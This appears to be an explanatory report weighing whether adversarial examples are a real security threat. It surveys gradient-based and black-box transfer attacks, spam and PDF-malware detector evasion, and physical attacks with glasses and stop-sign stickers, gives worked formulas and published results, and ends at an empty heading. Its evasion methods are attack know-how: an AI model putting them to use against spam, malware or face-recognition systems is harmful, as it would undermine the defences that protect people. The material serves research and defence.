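# Adversarial examples as a security threat to machine learning systems: the case for and against their significance

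## What is an adversarial example, and how is one found?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model err. The best-known cases are photographs. An attacker changes the pixels of a picture of a panda by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a program that had recognised the panda now labels it a gibbon. Researchers have since made adversarial examples from sound recordings, videos, text, emails and computer files. Since about 2014, many researchers have called adversarial examples a security threat to systems in everyday use, such as spam filters, malware scanners and the vision systems of driverless cars. Critics reply that real attackers have easier methods.

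### Classifiers, losses and gradients

Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are programs that take a list of numbers as input and assign it to one of a fixed set of classes. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, for instance, becomes a list of 784 brightness values. The classifier combines these values using adjustable numbers called weights and outputs a score or probability for each class.

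A very small classifier is enough to show how this works. Suppose a malware scanner reduces every file to three measurements and gives them the weights 2, −3 and 1. The negative weight belongs to a trait that is commoner in harmless files. For a malicious file with the measurements (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), the score is

$$2 \times 0.5 - 3 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.4 = 0.8$$

The scanner converts a score $s$ into a probability with the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which here gives 0.69. That is above one half, so the scanner correctly flags the file. Statisticians call this kind of model logistic regression.

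The loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from the right answer. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. For the file above, it is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. The loss would be close to zero if the scanner were nearly certain that the file was malicious, and it grows without limit as the probability it gives to that class falls towards zero.

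The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change, showing how the loss responds to small changes. Together, the slopes point in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. To train a model, developers hold the training data fixed and use gradients to shift the weights, step by step, so that the loss falls. An attacker uses the same kind of calculation but holds the weights fixed and shifts the input so that the loss rises. For the toy scanner, the gradient with respect to the input is (−0.62, 0.93, −0.31), so the loss rises if the attacker lowers the first and third measurements and raises the second.

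### The discovery in 2013

Two groups published this idea in 2013. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were studying deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of weighted sums. They expected a good network to tolerate tiny changes to an image, since such changes do not turn one object into another. To test this they took an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network $f$ give that label:

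$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values within the valid range. Solving the problem exactly is hard, so Szegedy and colleagues used a standard optimisation routine that trades the size of the change against the loss for the label $l$. It worked for every network and every sample they tried. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, labelled a whole column of altered photographs "ostrich". They had picked the photographs at random, and the altered copies looked just like the originals. They named such inputs "adversarial examples".

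Random noise does far less damage than designed changes. On handwritten digits, designed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, yet the classifier still got 51% right.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that an adversarial example made for one network often works on another, a tendency now called transfer. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half of a collection of digit images, and a third network on the other half. The second network misclassified 26.2% of the images made for the first, and the third misclassified 5.9%. When they enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, these figures rose to 98% and 43%, compared with less than 3% for random noise of that size. They presented these results as a puzzle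 about how networks generalise and did not propose an attack on any real system.

The other group started from security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) studied evasion, in which an attacker disguises a harmful input at the time of use and leaves the training data alone. They tested how easily an attacker could get a malicious PDF file past a learned detector. The detectors counted how often certain keywords occur in a file's internal structure. The attacker could only increase these counts, because adding an object to a PDF is easy but removing one tends to corrupt the file. Against a linear detector, which adds up weighted counts much as the toy scanner does, 5 to 10 added keywords were almost always enough to avoid detection. The detector's threshold was set so that it raised a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files.

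Neural networks were harder to fool at first, because their output is nearly flat far from the boundary between the classes, so the gradient there gives the attacker little guidance. Biggio and colleagues got round this by adding a term to the objective that moves the file's features towards those of known harmless files.

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an input that produces an error. Biggio and colleagues instead limited the size of the change and looked for the most confident error within that limit. They reasoned that a defender can stop an input that barely crosses the decision boundary by moving the threshold a little. Most later work follows Biggio and colleagues' approach.

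*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats the two discoveries as independent and traces attacks on linear spam filters back to 2004. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) credits Biggio's group with anticipating the finding in deep networks.

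### Two definitions

The term "adversarial example" has a broad sense and a narrow one. The broad sense, which comes from OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), covers any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. In the narrow sense, the input must also be a slightly changed copy of one that the model handles correctly. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines the term this way, as does *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026), which adds that people must be unable to see the change. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues falls in between, since it requires a modified input but sets no limit on the modification.

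A message that a spammer writes from scratch, rewording it until the filter lets it through, is an adversarial example only in the broad sense. It doesn't meet the narrow definition because it isn't a slightly altered version of an original message. A defence that makes the filter immune to small changes would not necessarily stop the message.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use the broad sense and argue that what matters about such an input is that an adversary supplied it. They also observe that much of the literature had shifted to the narrow sense while still citing security as its motive. A good deal of the later dispute comes from confusion between the two senses. People who call adversarial examples a proven danger may be thinking of spam and malware, while those who doubt that any criminal uses them are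 usually thinking of invisible changes to photographs. This report uses the broad sense unless it specifies the narrow one. The usual research arrangement is the small-perturbation setting, in which the attacker receives a random input and may change it only within a fixed small distance. This change is called the perturbation.

### Finding one with the gradient

Limiting the size of a perturbation requires a way to measure it, called a norm. The max norm is the largest change to any single value. The Euclidean norm is the straight-line distance between the original input and the changed one. The Manhattan norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, which suited the PDF experiment because there it equals the number of added keywords. A change of 0.2 to each of three values has a max norm of 0.2, a Euclidean norm of about 0.35 and a Manhattan norm of 0.6.

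With a norm and a limit $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), the attacker's problem takes the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights, $L$ the loss and $\delta$ the perturbation. The attacker looks for the allowed change that makes the model most wrong. The limit on $\delta$ has to be fairly tight for the problem to be meaningful. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half of its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label. For the max norm, Fenaux and colleagues use a public benchmark's limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet,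 which has larger photographs in a thousand classes. An ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels per colour, so these limits allow shifts of up to eight levels for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the quickest way to an approximate answer, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

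Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus sign of each entry. Under the max norm, the attacker can change each pixel independently by up to $\varepsilon$. If the loss were linear in the input, the attacker would increase it most by changing every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. The formula makes this change using a single gradient calculation.

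For the toy scanner the signs are (−, +, −), which means that each value moves against the sign of its weight. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.2 the measurements go from (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.4, 0.2), and the score becomes

$$2 \times 0.3 - 3 \times 0.4 + 1 \times 0.2 = -0.4$$

The probability falls from 0.69 to 0.40 and the loss rises from 0.37 to 0.91, so the scanner passes the malicious file. Of the eight ways to move three values up or down by 0.2, only this one makes the score negative, which is why random changes of the same size seldom work. The score drops by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' sizes, here 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so any $\varepsilon$ above about 0.13 would have made it negative.

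For logistic regression, the method finds the most harmful change within the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of those altered with $\varepsilon$ = 0.25. That is a big change for a photograph, but the digits are close to pure black and white and people can still read them. In a deep network the loss is curved, so the single step only approximates the most harmful change. It still caused one network to misclassify 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The panda picture, from the same paper, used $\varepsilon$ = 0.007, about one brightness level.

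Where the loss curves, several small steps do better than one large one. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step and corrected the image after each repetition, so that no pixel strayed further than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. Mądry and colleagues wrote the general form, known as projected gradient descent:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

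The attacker computes a new gradient at the current image $x^t$, takes a step of size $\alpha$, and applies the projection $\Pi$, which moves any result outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. Under the max norm, this means limiting each pixel's change to at most $\varepsilon$. The 2013 attack on PDF detectors already had a similar projection step. Repetition would gain nothing against the toy scanner, because its gradient has the same signs everywhere.

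The procedure is not guaranteed to find the worst input. To see how close it comes, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but with nearly equal losses. The researchers took this as evidence that no other gradient-based method would do much better, but they did not rule out rare inputs with much higher loss that gradients do not lead to.

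### Describing an attack

A threat model states explicitly what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that even research with no security purpose needs one, because without it a claim that a model is robust is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. Figures from different threat models also cannot be compared, a point that *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the world, repeats for attack success rates.

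An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular label that the attacker has chosen. To make the one-step method targeted, the attacker replaces the correct label with the chosen label $t$ and goes down the slope instead of up:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

Targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent when there are only two classes, but they differ greatly on ImageNet, which has a thousand. An untargeted attack there may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also targeted the label that the network rated least likely, to cause errors such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane.

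The attacker's knowledge of the model matters just as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals, and in a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. Few outsiders see the weights of a commercial system, but researchers still test mostly in the white-box setting because it permits the strongest attacks, and because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is known, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains.

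In one kind of black-box attack, the attacker queries the model and estimates the gradient from its answers. Raising the toy scanner's first measurement from 0.5 to 0.51 moves the probability from 0.690 to 0.694, which shows that the first weight is positive. Two more such queries give the signs of the other two weights. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so this approach would need about that many queries for a single step. Published methods need fewer queries, but they still need repeated access, and Fenaux and colleagues argue that limiting the query rate stops most of them.

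Transfer allows an attack with few queries or none. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and sends the result to the real target. Biggio and colleagues tried this on their PDF detectors with a substitute trained on only 100 files, which they had labelled by querying the target. Evasion was only slightly less likely than with full knowledge of the target. Fenaux and colleagues consider transfer the most realistic of the three routes for an outsider. In their tests of nine attacks on 181 image classifiers, transfer worked better when both the substitute and the target had been trained to resist attacks, or neither had.

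A model's test error is the share of unaltered test inputs it gets wrong. Its robust accuracy is the share of test inputs it still gets right under the strongest attack tried within a fixed perturbation size. Trying a better attack can lower this figure but never raise it. The table gives Mądry and colleagues' results for a CIFAR-10 network they trained on adversarial examples, with a max-norm limit of 8 brightness levels.

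| Attack on the network | Share of images still correct |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| White-box, one step | 56.1% |
| White-box, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| White-box, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| Transfer from a separately trained copy, 7 steps | 64.2% |
| Transfer from a copy trained only on ordinary images, 7 steps | 86.0% |

The network has a test error of 12.7% and, on this evidence, a robust accuracy of at most 45.8%. Someone who tried only the attack in the last row would have concluded that the network was almost immune.

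## Why did security researchers take them seriously?

The case for treating adversarial examples as a security threat combines five claims:

1. An attacker chooses the inputs, so what a system meets in use need not resemble the data its developers trained and tested it on.
2. An attacker who finds one error can use it again and again.
3. Adversarial examples transfer between models, so the attacker needs no access to the target's internals.
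4. A secure system has to withstand a capable attacker and cannot depend on keeping its design secret.
5. If a trivial change makes a model fail, nobody can vouch for its answers on the other inputs an attacker might choose.

Researchers had evidence for the first two before deep learning became popular. It came from spam.

### Spam filters in 2004 and 2005

The standard spam filter of the early 2000s used naive Bayes, a method that compares how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and treats the words as independent of one another. For a message $x$ with word features $x_i$, it computes

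$$\ln\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legitimate}\mid x)} = \ln\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_i \ln\frac{P(x_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid \text{legitimate})}$$

Each word contributes its own term to the sum, so the filter is linear, like the toy malware scanner. Suppose a certain word appears in 10% of legitimate messages and 1% of spam. Adding it to a message divides the odds of spam by 11, because its absence had raised those odds by a factor of 1.1 and its presence divides them by 10. Adding three such words cuts odds of 1,000 to 1 to about 3 to 4, so a filter that blocks only messages more likely to be spam than not will let the message through.

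Spammers learned by trial and error to pad their messages with innocent words. In early 2004 John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, described a more methodical way to choose those words at a conference at MIT. He sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each time adding a fixed number of random words, according to a BBC article excerpted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004). Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter that learned which words to add.

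In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) measured how much harm a simulated spammer could do with complete knowledge of a spam filter. The test collection, from a linguistics mailing list, held 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered, all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each, and 408 when the spammer could only swap words for synonyms.

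The filter's results on ordinary mail did not reveal this failure. Dalvi and colleagues traced it to an assumption behind nearly all such algorithms, that the process producing the data does not depend on the classifier. Some learning methods allow for data that drift over time, but not for drift that depends on the classifier.

They also built a filter that checks whether a message could be spam in disguise. It missed only 93 of the padded messages and blocked no legitimate mail. However, they had given this filter the spammer's exact options and costs, which a real defender would have to guess. When they let the two sides take turns, the contest never settled. Words that the spammer overused stopped working as a disguise, dropped out of use, and then became effective again.

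Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that no real spammer has perfect knowledge of a filter. Their attacker could only send messages to a test account and see which ones arrived. Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. The attacker starts with a legitimate message that gets through and edits it step by step towards the spam, keeping an edit only if the message still gets through. Where possible, it also replaces two of the remaining differences from the spam with one. Lowd and Meek proved that the final message never has more than twice the minimum number of changes to the spam needed to pass the filter, and in their tests it never exceeded that minimum by more than half.

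The median attack changed only 10 to 34 words but took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the list of words available. The attacker failed at the outset in 16% of runs against the naive Bayes filter and 28% against the other, because swapping words in the body of the message did not reveal any word that affected the verdict.

### Using one error many times

An attacker may need thousands of queries to get one message past a filter, but only has to make them once. A filter that wrongly passes one spam message in 1,000 works well against a sender who never adapts. But a sender who keeps rewording the message, with an independent one-in-1,000 chance each time, needs 1,000 attempts on average to find a version that passes. Every copy of that version then passes until someone changes the filter. A spammer who makes 9,000 queries and then writes to a million addresses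 behind the same filter has used less than one query per hundred recipients.

This reasoning depends on many targets sharing one unchanging model. Personal filters weaken it, because each learns from its owner's mail. The programmer Tim Peters, quoted in Becker's *spam classification breaker* (2004), pointed out that a spammer without access to that mail has to work out which words look innocent to each recipient. Frequent retraining also weakens it. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns about a filter today would be useful tomorrow.

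Vassilev and colleagues describe later work that strengthened the claim. Researchers found "universal" perturbations, single small patterns that cause errors when added to most images, so an attacker does not have to repeat the calculation for each new picture. The same pattern also tends to work on networks of different designs.

### How deep networks became a security problem

Szegedy and colleagues had no security motive, while Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors continued earlier work on spam. The two lines of research came together because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that those made for one model often fool another. An attacker could therefore exploit the weakness without ever having seen the target model.

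An attacker still seemed to need a large labelled training set, similar to the target's own, to build a stand-in for the target. Szegedy and colleagues had used such a set in their transfer tests. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues removed this requirement. They defined adversarial examples as malicious inputs, and named disguised malware and misdirected vehicles as possible uses. Their opening illustration was a stop sign that a network takes for a yield sign. They had altered only the digital image, however, and attacks on physical signs raise additional difficulties. Goodfellow, who had devised the fast gradient sign method, was a co-author.

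### The 2016 black-box experiment

Papernot and colleagues let the target label the training data for its own stand-in. Their attacker can submit inputs and see the label that comes back, but knows nothing of the model's design, weights or training data. (Vassilev and colleagues describe the queries as using the target's confidence scores, but the experiment used only labels, and discarded the probabilities that Amazon supplied.)

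The attacker starts with about 100 images of the right general kind, asks the target to label them, and trains a substitute network on the answers. To get more training data, the attacker makes a new image from each existing one:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_k(x)\big)$$

Here $k$ is the label that the target gave to $x$, $F_k$ is the substitute's output for that label, and $\lambda$ is a step size, usually 0.1. The formula moves the image in a direction that changes the substitute's output quickly, because the target's answers should be most informative there. Random noise did not work as a source of new images. The target labels the new images, the attacker retrains the substitute, and the cycle repeats. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The attacker then runs the fast gradient sign method on the substitute and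 sends the resulting images to the target.

The first target was a neural network hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained models for customers online. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits, and MetaMind trained a classifier on them without revealing how. The classifier got 94.97% of ordinary digits right. Starting from 150 digits in a public test set, the researchers built a substitute that was only 81.20% accurate, but MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the 10,000 altered digits they made with the substitute. They then repeated the attack starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. This second substitute was only 67.00% accurate after 6,400 queries, but MetaMind's classifier still misclassified 78.72% of the altered digits.

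Papernot and colleagues could therefore use a poor copy of the target model, as long as its gradient pointed roughly the same way as the target's. An earlier attack, which tried to recover a model's exact weights, had needed 108,200 queries for a small network with 2,225 weights. In a separate test on a digit-recognition network they had trained themselves, the signs of the two gradients agreed far more often than expected by chance, mostly at the pixels that matter for telling digits apart.

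The method also worked on models hosted by Amazon and Google. Papernot and colleagues tried two kinds of substitute on these models, a neural network and a logistic regression. They also tested a refined procedure that extends only a random sample of the images in later rounds. The table shows the share of altered digits that each service misclassified. Both services classified about 92% of ordinary digits correctly.

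| Queries | Substitute | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Neural network | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| 800 | Logistic regression | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (refined procedure) | Neural network | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| 2,000 (refined procedure) | Logistic regression | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | Neural network | 96.78% | 97.17% |
| 6,400 | Logistic regression | 96.43% | 92.05% |

Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a logistic regression, which Goodfellow and colleagues had already found easy to fool. Papernot and colleagues never learned which technique Google's model used. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), a companion paper, reports that adversarial examples transfer between different machine learning techniques as well as within one, so an attacker can succeed without knowing the target's technique.

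The experiment showed that keeping a model's internals secret does not prevent an attack. It was less conclusive about commercial systems in real use. The researchers had all three services train digit classifiers for their own accounts, so nobody was relying on the answers. The perturbation was large ($\varepsilon$ = 0.3), although people could still read the digits. Any wrong digit counted as a success, and as the perturbation grew, MetaMind classified most of the altered digits as 4s and 8s. Causing a specific error, such as a fraudster might want in making a 1 read as a 9, is harder. Papernot and colleagues also trained their own classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign, and perturbations of the same size caused errors on 64% to 69% of images.

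### Secrecy and the capable attacker

Designers of locks and ciphers assume that an opponent will eventually learn how the mechanism works, and researchers who test models in the white-box setting assume the same.

Papernot and colleagues gave a concrete reason to follow this rule. Several early defences worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker, which they called gradient masking. One of these, defensive distillation, trains a network so that its output barely changes near the training images. The fast gradient sign method then fails when an attacker applies it directly to the network. When they applied it to a substitute instead, the resulting images fooled the defended network at every setting of the defence they tried, because the substitute had learned the same boundaries between digits without the flattened output.

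Adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on adversarial examples, gave a more mixed result. A network trained with perturbations of 0.15 misclassified 10.12% of images when the attacker used the network's own gradient with a perturbation of 0.3, but 38.54% when the attacker used a substitute model instead. The attacker with less knowledge did better, so the direct test had overstated the network's security. But when Papernot and colleagues trained with perturbations of 0.3, the substitute attack at that size succeeded on only 1.31% of images. Their black-box attack therefore had a partial defense from the beginning, at least on digits.

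Another possible defence is to limit the number of queries. Papernot and colleagues replied that an attacker can spread the queries, only 800 in total, over many accounts. They conceded, however, that models with larger inputs or more complex behaviour require more queries.

Security researchers assume a capable attacker to work out what a designer should prepare for, not to predict what criminals will do. Critics answer that such an attacker would usually choose something easier than a tiny perturbation.

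### The missing guarantee

The broadest of the five claims, and the easiest to overstate, is that a model which fails on trivial changes offers no guarantee anywhere. Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for the machine learning algorithms in wide use. Without a proof, confidence in a model rests on tests, and tests on ordinary inputs are weak evidence of how it will handle inputs chosen to make it fail, such as the altered panda.

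A single adversarial example shows that a model is not reliable on every image close to its test images, but it doesn't show that the model fails often. Random noise rarely does as much damage as a designed change, so a system that faces only accidental changes to its inputs may work well for years. These failures become a security problem when an attacker can search for them.

Passing a test with small changes doesn't guarantee that a model will withstand larger ones. The network that Papernot and colleagues trained with perturbations of 0.3 misclassified 0.91% of images under a direct attack of that size, but 29.56% when the perturbation grew to 0.4. An attacker who writes a spam message from scratch has no limit on the size of the change.

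### How official bodies classify the threat

In the 2025 edition of AI 100-2, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive models mainly by the attacker's goal: disrupting the service, making the model give wrong answers, or extracting private information. They place evasion (NISTAML.022) in the second group, integrity violations, along with several kinds of tampering with training data. Black-box evasion has its own identifier, NISTAML.025, and they call black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use only the access that ordinary users have. The separate list for generative models has no entry for evasion, but its integrity group includes prompt injection, in which an attacker supplies text that overrides a model's instructions.

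These categories describe the kind of harm but not how often it happens. Vassilev and colleagues decline to say how much risk is acceptable, since that depends on the use. They list several evasion attacks on commercial security products, but add that these were researchers' demonstrations and led to no attacks in the wild.

*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue kept by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Its July 2026 release rates the maturity of each technique as "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized". It rates evasion ("Evade AI Model") as "Realized", but this is weaker evidence for small perturbations than it appears, because the entry also covers deepfakes that fool face or voice checks. Obtaining published attack software, such as the research libraries CleverHans and Foolbox, is also rated "Realized", though that entry includes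 tools not designed for attacking AI. Developing one's own adversarial attack is rated only "Demonstrated".

The definition in MITRE's *Craft Adversarial Data* falls between the broad and narrow senses of "adversarial example". The input must be modified, and the change is typically small enough that people see the data as unaltered, but the definition also covers attackers who don't care whether anyone notices. The catalogued methods range from white-box optimisation to manual changes, so they include both a researcher computing gradients and a spammer padding a message with innocent words.

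## Do the attacks work in the physical world?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers gave the model a digital file and controlled every value in it. A spammer has that kind of control over an email, but someone who wants to fool a face-recognition camera or a car has to change a real object and let the camera photograph it. Since 2016 researchers have tried this with printed photographs, glasses, road signs and whole cars.

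These experiments bear on three claims that are easy to confuse. The evidence is strong for the first, that an object can fool a trained model. It is patchy for the second, that an object can fool a finished product containing such a model. The third is that people come to harm as a result, and the closest the experiments come to showing this is a crash in simulated traffic.

### What a physical attack has to survive

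As a car approaches a road sign, the sign grows in the camera's view and the viewing angle changes. Light, weather and dirt on the lens also vary. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists further obstacles: the attacker can alter the sign but not the background, printers do not reproduce colours exactly, and a camera may not register a very small change.

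Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, measured how much printing distorts a perturbation. When they could alter a whole face digitally, they fooled a face-recognition network by shifting each pixel by an average of 1.7 brightness levels. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, more than ten times the size of that shift.

Even so, many adversarial images still fool a network after being printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial versions of ImageNet photographs, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages by hand with a phone. Software used codes in the corners of each page to crop the pictures, which were then fed to the network they were made to fool. The researchers did not adapt the images to withstand being photographed. The table shows their results for about 100 randomly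 chosen images per method, with changes to each pixel limited to 16 brightness levels.

| Attack | Altered images correct, digital | Altered images correct, photographed | Unaltered images correct, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Several steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Several steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The simplest attack remained almost as effective after its images were printed and photographed, while the attack that worked best digitally lost most of its effect. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attacks with repeated steps produce finer patterns, which the printer and camera are more likely to destroy. In separate digital tests, changing the brightness and contrast had little effect on the perturbations, but blur, noise and JPEG compression stopped up to 80–90% of the multi-step images from fooling the classifier.

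The size of the change also mattered. With a limit of 2 levels, the one-step attack lowered accuracy on the photographs only from 65.7% to 54.5%. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) tests a way to make such small changes survive printing and photography. The attacker computes the loss from the model's answer to a photograph of the printout, so the search accounts for distortions from the printer and camera. With limits of 2 to 16 levels, this reduced accuracy to zero in many cases. But the test used only six images, and the camera faced a flat sheet of paper.

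### Spectacles that fool face recognition

Sharif and colleagues designed their attack for the physical world from the start. They confined the perturbation to the front of a pair of spectacle frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image, and allowed large colour changes there. To find the colours, they solved

$$\min_r \; \sum_{x \in X} L(x + r,\, t) + \kappa_1 \mathrm{TV}(r) + \kappa_2 \mathrm{NPS}(r)$$

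Here $X$ is a set of photographs of the attacker, $r$ is the pattern on the frames, and $L$ is the loss for the person $t$ whom the attacker wants to impersonate. Because one pattern must work on every photograph in the set, it cannot depend on a particular pose or expression. The second term, total variation, penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which cameras capture poorly. The third, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer cannot produce. The constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ weight the two penalties. During the search, the researchers also shifted and rotated the frames slightly at random, because real glasses move on a face.

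The researchers printed the frames on photo paper for about $0.22 a pair and stuck them to real glasses. Three of them wore the glasses to test two face-recognition networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. In dodging, the wearer only has to avoid being recognised. In impersonation, the network must misidentify the wearer as a particular other person, whom the researchers chose at random. The last column counts only impersonations that passed a confidence threshold a real operator might set.

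| Wearer | People the network knows | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| B | 10 | 97.22% | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| C (larger frames) | 10 | 80.00% | 16.13% | 0% |
| A | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 | 100% | 16.22% | 0% |
| C | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dodging was reliable, but the success of impersonation depended heavily on who was impersonating whom. Conditions also favored the attackers. They knew the networks' weights, stood at a fixed distance in a room without exterior windows, and kept a neutral expression.

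Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial face-recognition service, which they had trained on the same ten people. All four attempted impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries, but the researchers altered digital images and never wore the glasses. In several images, randomly coloured glasses were enough to prevent correct identification, so that result depended little on how the glasses were designed.

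### Stickers on a stop sign

A road sign has to fool the model from many distances and angles. Eykholt and colleagues handled this by minimising an average over many views:

$$\min_\delta \; \lambda \|M \cdot \delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\Big[L\big(f(x_i + T_i(M \cdot \delta)),\, t\big)\Big]$$

The views $x_i$ include real photographs of signs at different distances, angles and light levels, and versions that the researchers digitally cropped, brightened or distorted. The mask $M$ keeps the perturbation $\delta$ within chosen patches of the sign, and $T_i$ moves and turns those patches to match the sign in each view. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average loss over all the views, $t$ is the label the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises large changes.

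Minimising the average loss favours patterns that work moderately well everywhere. Suppose one pattern gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.99 from nearby and 0.01 from far away, while another gives it 0.6 at both distances. The average loss is 2.3 for the first pattern and 0.5 for the second, so the search selects the second.

The researchers chose the mask by first running the search over the whole sign with a penalty that concentrates the change in a few places. They then put patches in those places and shaped them like graffiti, which passers-by would probably ignore.

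The attackers wanted the model to classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They tested 15 positions, from 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. A full-size poster and black and white rectangles each succeeded in all 15 positions, and stickers shaped like words succeeded in 10. With the rectangles, the model's confidence in the speed limit ranged from 0.37 to 0.79. In video from a phone mounted on a car moving at up to 20 mph, the rectangles succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Rectangles designed for a second classifier succeeded against it in 80% of positions and 87.5% of video frames.

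The researchers had built both classifiers themselves and used the classifiers' weights to design the attack. They also cropped each image to the sign by hand. When they cropped less exactly, the attacker's chosen label came up less often, in 70% of cases for one classifier and 60% for the other, though the classifiers still got the sign wrong in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

In 2017, Athalye and colleagues designed adversarial objects by averaging over simulated views, then 3D-printed them, including a model turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle. Eykholt and colleagues objected that simulation can miss subtle physical effects and that the printed objects were small replicas. The same year, Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch, a conspicuous printed sticker that an attacker puts beside an object instead of altering it. Their best-known patch made a classifier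 report a toaster. The patch, the glasses and the stop signs all rely on visible changes, so their success does not show that the invisible changes of the small-perturbation setting work outdoors.

### Do they fool a detector?

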